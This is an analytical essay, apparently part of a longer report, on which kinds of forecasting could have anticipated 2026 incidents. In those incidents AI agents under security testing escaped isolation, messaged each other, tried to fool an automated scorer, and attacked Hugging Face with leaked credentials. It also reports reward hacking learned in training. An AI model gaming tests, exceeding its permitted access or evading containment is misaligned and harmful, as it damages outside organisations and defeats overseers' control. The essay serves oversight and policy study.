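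Anthropic's position in 2026 fits Dafoe's account quite well. Its chief executive called for slower progress in September, while METR was inside the company finding that progress had roughly doubled. Extending the trend would have predicted the company's behaviour better than relying on its chief executive's stated wishes. The next year's growth still isn't inevitable, because a binding agreement would change the incentives that produced the trend. A forecast is more useful to a government if it gives the expected date with and without such an agreement.

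## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about where to look

Analysts who study models, companies or trends can rarely check their warnings against a real event. They could in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Comparing what analysts had published before then with what happened gives some idea of how much they could foresee with each approach.

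### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a hidden flag. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through software they shared. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

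The agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Early accounts, such as the one in Fortune (2026), had said they were looking for the answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could probably have passed without attacking anyone. A threat model that assumed an attacker with a sensible reason to attack would have missed this case.

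Anthropic's agents also escaped security tests and hacked other companies, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Meta and Google have also disclosed that models entered outside organisations during tests. The OpenAI case is by far the best documented, so most of the comparison must rely on it.

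### Warnings before July

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, on 26 June, 15 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Readers could have taken this as a warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would look for illegitimate ways to pass a hard test.

But GPT-5.6 Sol played the smaller part. A research model of similar size was mainly responsible. OpenAI used this model only internally and had trained it to be very persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it, so outsiders could not expect a system card for it. System cards for other models had described agents overstepping their limits, but readers would have had to guess that a model they didn't know about did the same.

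Capability tests had also given a partial warning. In April, Mythos Preview took over AISI's weakly defended test network. Three months later, OpenAI's agents got into what the company calls hardened production systems. These agents were different models from Mythos Preview, and hundreds of them worked together, so no one could have predicted from AISI's result how far they would get.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, released on 19 May, was the closest of the published warnings. METR had looked at the right agents, those working inside AI companies, and warned of overreach on hard tasks and of small rogue deployments that would soon become more robust. The report was less specific about how trouble would start, and its summary did not name an outside company as a likely victim or a cybersecurity test as a likely setting.

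The July attack also only partly fits METR's idea of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started all the agents and many of them stopped when their runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers about a day after an alert on 19 July, which is consistent with METR's view that a large deployment couldn't go unnoticed in an active investigation. But nobody was actively investigating the agents while they attacked Hugging Face, and the alert came six days after the attack ended.

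Trend reports were right about the general direction. AISI's report of December 2025 had shown AI systems improving quickly at cyber tasks. On 4 June, a House subcommittee held a hearing on how advanced models and agents were changing cybersecurity. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses from Google and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Someone responsible for security at Hugging Face could have taken this as a reason to prepare for stronger automated attacks, whoever launched them, but it gave much less reason to inspect the servers on which an AI company tests its own models.

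The most specific warnings were inside OpenAI, and nobody published them until after the attack. The table compares OpenAI's later account with what the public could read at the time.

| Dates in 2026 | Public | Inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | METR publishes its Frontier Risk Report | Agents in training leave notes for one another and then get onto the internet |
| 4 June | The House subcommittee holds its hearing | |
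| 26 and 27 June | METR publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents take control of the shared software. Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 4 to 7 July | | The shared software fails. OpenAI discovers that agents had taken it over, makes repairs and resumes cyber tests |
| 8 to 13 July | | Agents set up a new message board and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach, and OpenAI then says that its models were involved | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach on 20 July |

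METR's May report was already out of date when it appeared, because it covered the period up to 16 March and the agents had begun leaving each other notes a week before publication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. These signs look clearer in hindsight, since the people who received the June alert didn't know that an attack would follow. But they had linked the activity to a particular test and knew that agents were using the shared software to communicate, so they had much more information than any outside analyst.

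### Which analysis could have seen each cause

One cause was the models' own conduct. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that the models had increasingly been learning to cheat. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to reach the original and copied it. It received a reward for the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. The repairs of early July therefore removed the agents' message board but not their habit of looking for one. Agents that had trained while the old board existed set up a new one by 8 July.

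A system-level analyst could have found this by examining the model's behavior during training as well as its scores afterwards. OpenAI did so only after the attack, when it knew what to look for. It also built a test of how readily agents break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In early results, agents were more than 100 times less prone to this when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. If this result holds up, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on the setting. It also means that someone who tested only the customer version could have found little wrong.

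The number of agents acting together was another cause. METR found that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances on the test. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the rest. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

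Suppose one agent in a thousand would find such credentials. An evaluator who runs ten copies separately has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it happen. With 1,200 copies, the chance that at least one finds them is about 70 percent, and if the copies can communicate, that one can share the credentials with the rest.

A system-level evaluator could look for this by running hundreds of copies together, though that would be expensive. It would be cheaper for a developer-level assessor to check whether agents running at the same time share any software through which they could communicate. Kasirzadeh's 2024 warning about the combined danger of several models fits the July attack well, but it was too general for OpenAI to use in deciding which of its systems to check.

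One model's actions also made another more dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. Assessing each model separately in a clean environment would not have revealed this risk.

The test's setup was a third cause. In OpenAI's runs, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. These unsolved tasks gave agents a reason to look for a way round the test, and the shared software let them do it together. When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, its leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand how significant the agents' communication was.

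An auditor inside OpenAI could have found these faults in the company's logs and incident records. A trend-level analyst wouldn't have noticed any of them, and a test of the model in another laboratory wouldn't have reproduced them. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

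Competition may also have contributed, but the evidence for this is thin. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the outside investigation, and none was about commercial pressure. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other towards superintelligence. Such a race could help explain why OpenAI resumed cyber tests a day after repairing a compromised system, but the testimony doesn't show that competition was the reason.

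The best evidence for a structural cause is OpenAI's account of persistence. The company says persistent models are crucial for solving complex tasks, but that persistence can amplify misalignment. Every developer whose customers want agents that finish difficult work has a similar incentive to train this trait. An industry analyst could have identified that incentive before July without seeing any company's logs. But to find out whether pressure affected the decisions of June and July, investigators would need to interview the people who made them and read their messages.

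### Preparing for the next incident

On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. He argued that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He also warned that agents work so quickly and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

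METR had the same difficulty when it investigated the July attack. Its team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

Painter asked companies and the federal government to publish more about what advanced models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. An analyst with logs from several companies could see whether the same behaviour appears in different models, which no single system card would show.

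Regular reporting might have helped in this case. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and accessing the internet, which they were forbidden to do. If the company had been required to report this promptly to an outside evaluator, someone with no stake in finishing the tests could have asked about it in June. But the evaluator would have needed to recognise its importance, which OpenAI's own responders failed to do a month later with more evidence.

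The August investigation left out three questions that METR had proposed for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI's report provides some evidence on the third. These questions matter more for predicting the next incident than the exact order of events in July.

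Some senators preferred to make companies pay for the harm their agents cause. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, who summed up the rule as "if you break it, you pay for it". Liu also reports that an advocacy group has sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. Liability would give a company a financial reason to look for dangers, including in unreleased models, though the company would still have to work out which dangers to look for. It would work less well for a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage.

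### How much the comparison can prove

Developer-level analysis does best in this comparison partly because the incidents were computer intrusions by agents that companies were testing, which assessors inside those companies are well placed to foresee. The incidents provide almost no evidence about which approach would give the first warning of an engineered pandemic or a gradual loss of human influence. They were also far from catastrophic, and the investigation didn't cover whether the same agents would have been willing to cause a catastrophe.

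There are also very few cases. Even if all three levels of analysis were equally good at giving warnings, one would probably look best after a single well-documented attack. The disclosures by other companies add less evidence than they seem to, because developers use similar training methods and run similar tests. A shared flaw could cause several incidents in one summer, and those incidents would not be independent tests of the analysts' methods.

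Much of the evidence comes from the companies concerned. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered and could redact any non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. But the investigation did not cover the events of May, so the public account of the earliest warning signs comes from OpenAI. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting its report, it was aware the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Two experts write in Common Dreams that, as far as they know, nobody has examined the incident without OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony.

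Another problem is that nobody has counted the warnings that did not come true. Suppose that model testers published 40 warnings in the first half of 2026 and four came true, while trend analysts published five and one came true. The testers would have more successes, but only 10% of their warnings would have come true, compared with 20% of the trend analysts' warnings. Anyone who compares only the successes will tend to favour whichever group warns most.

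Vague warnings are also easy to match to events afterwards. In November 2026, technical failures halted air travel in the United States and disrupted some banking services. bdnews24's *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the top US homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems and said the recent outages were not tied to cyberattacks. Someone who had predicted "serious disruption from AI" that autumn might easily have counted the outages as confirmation. A prediction that named the kind of agent, the setting and a deadline would have been much harder to match to them.
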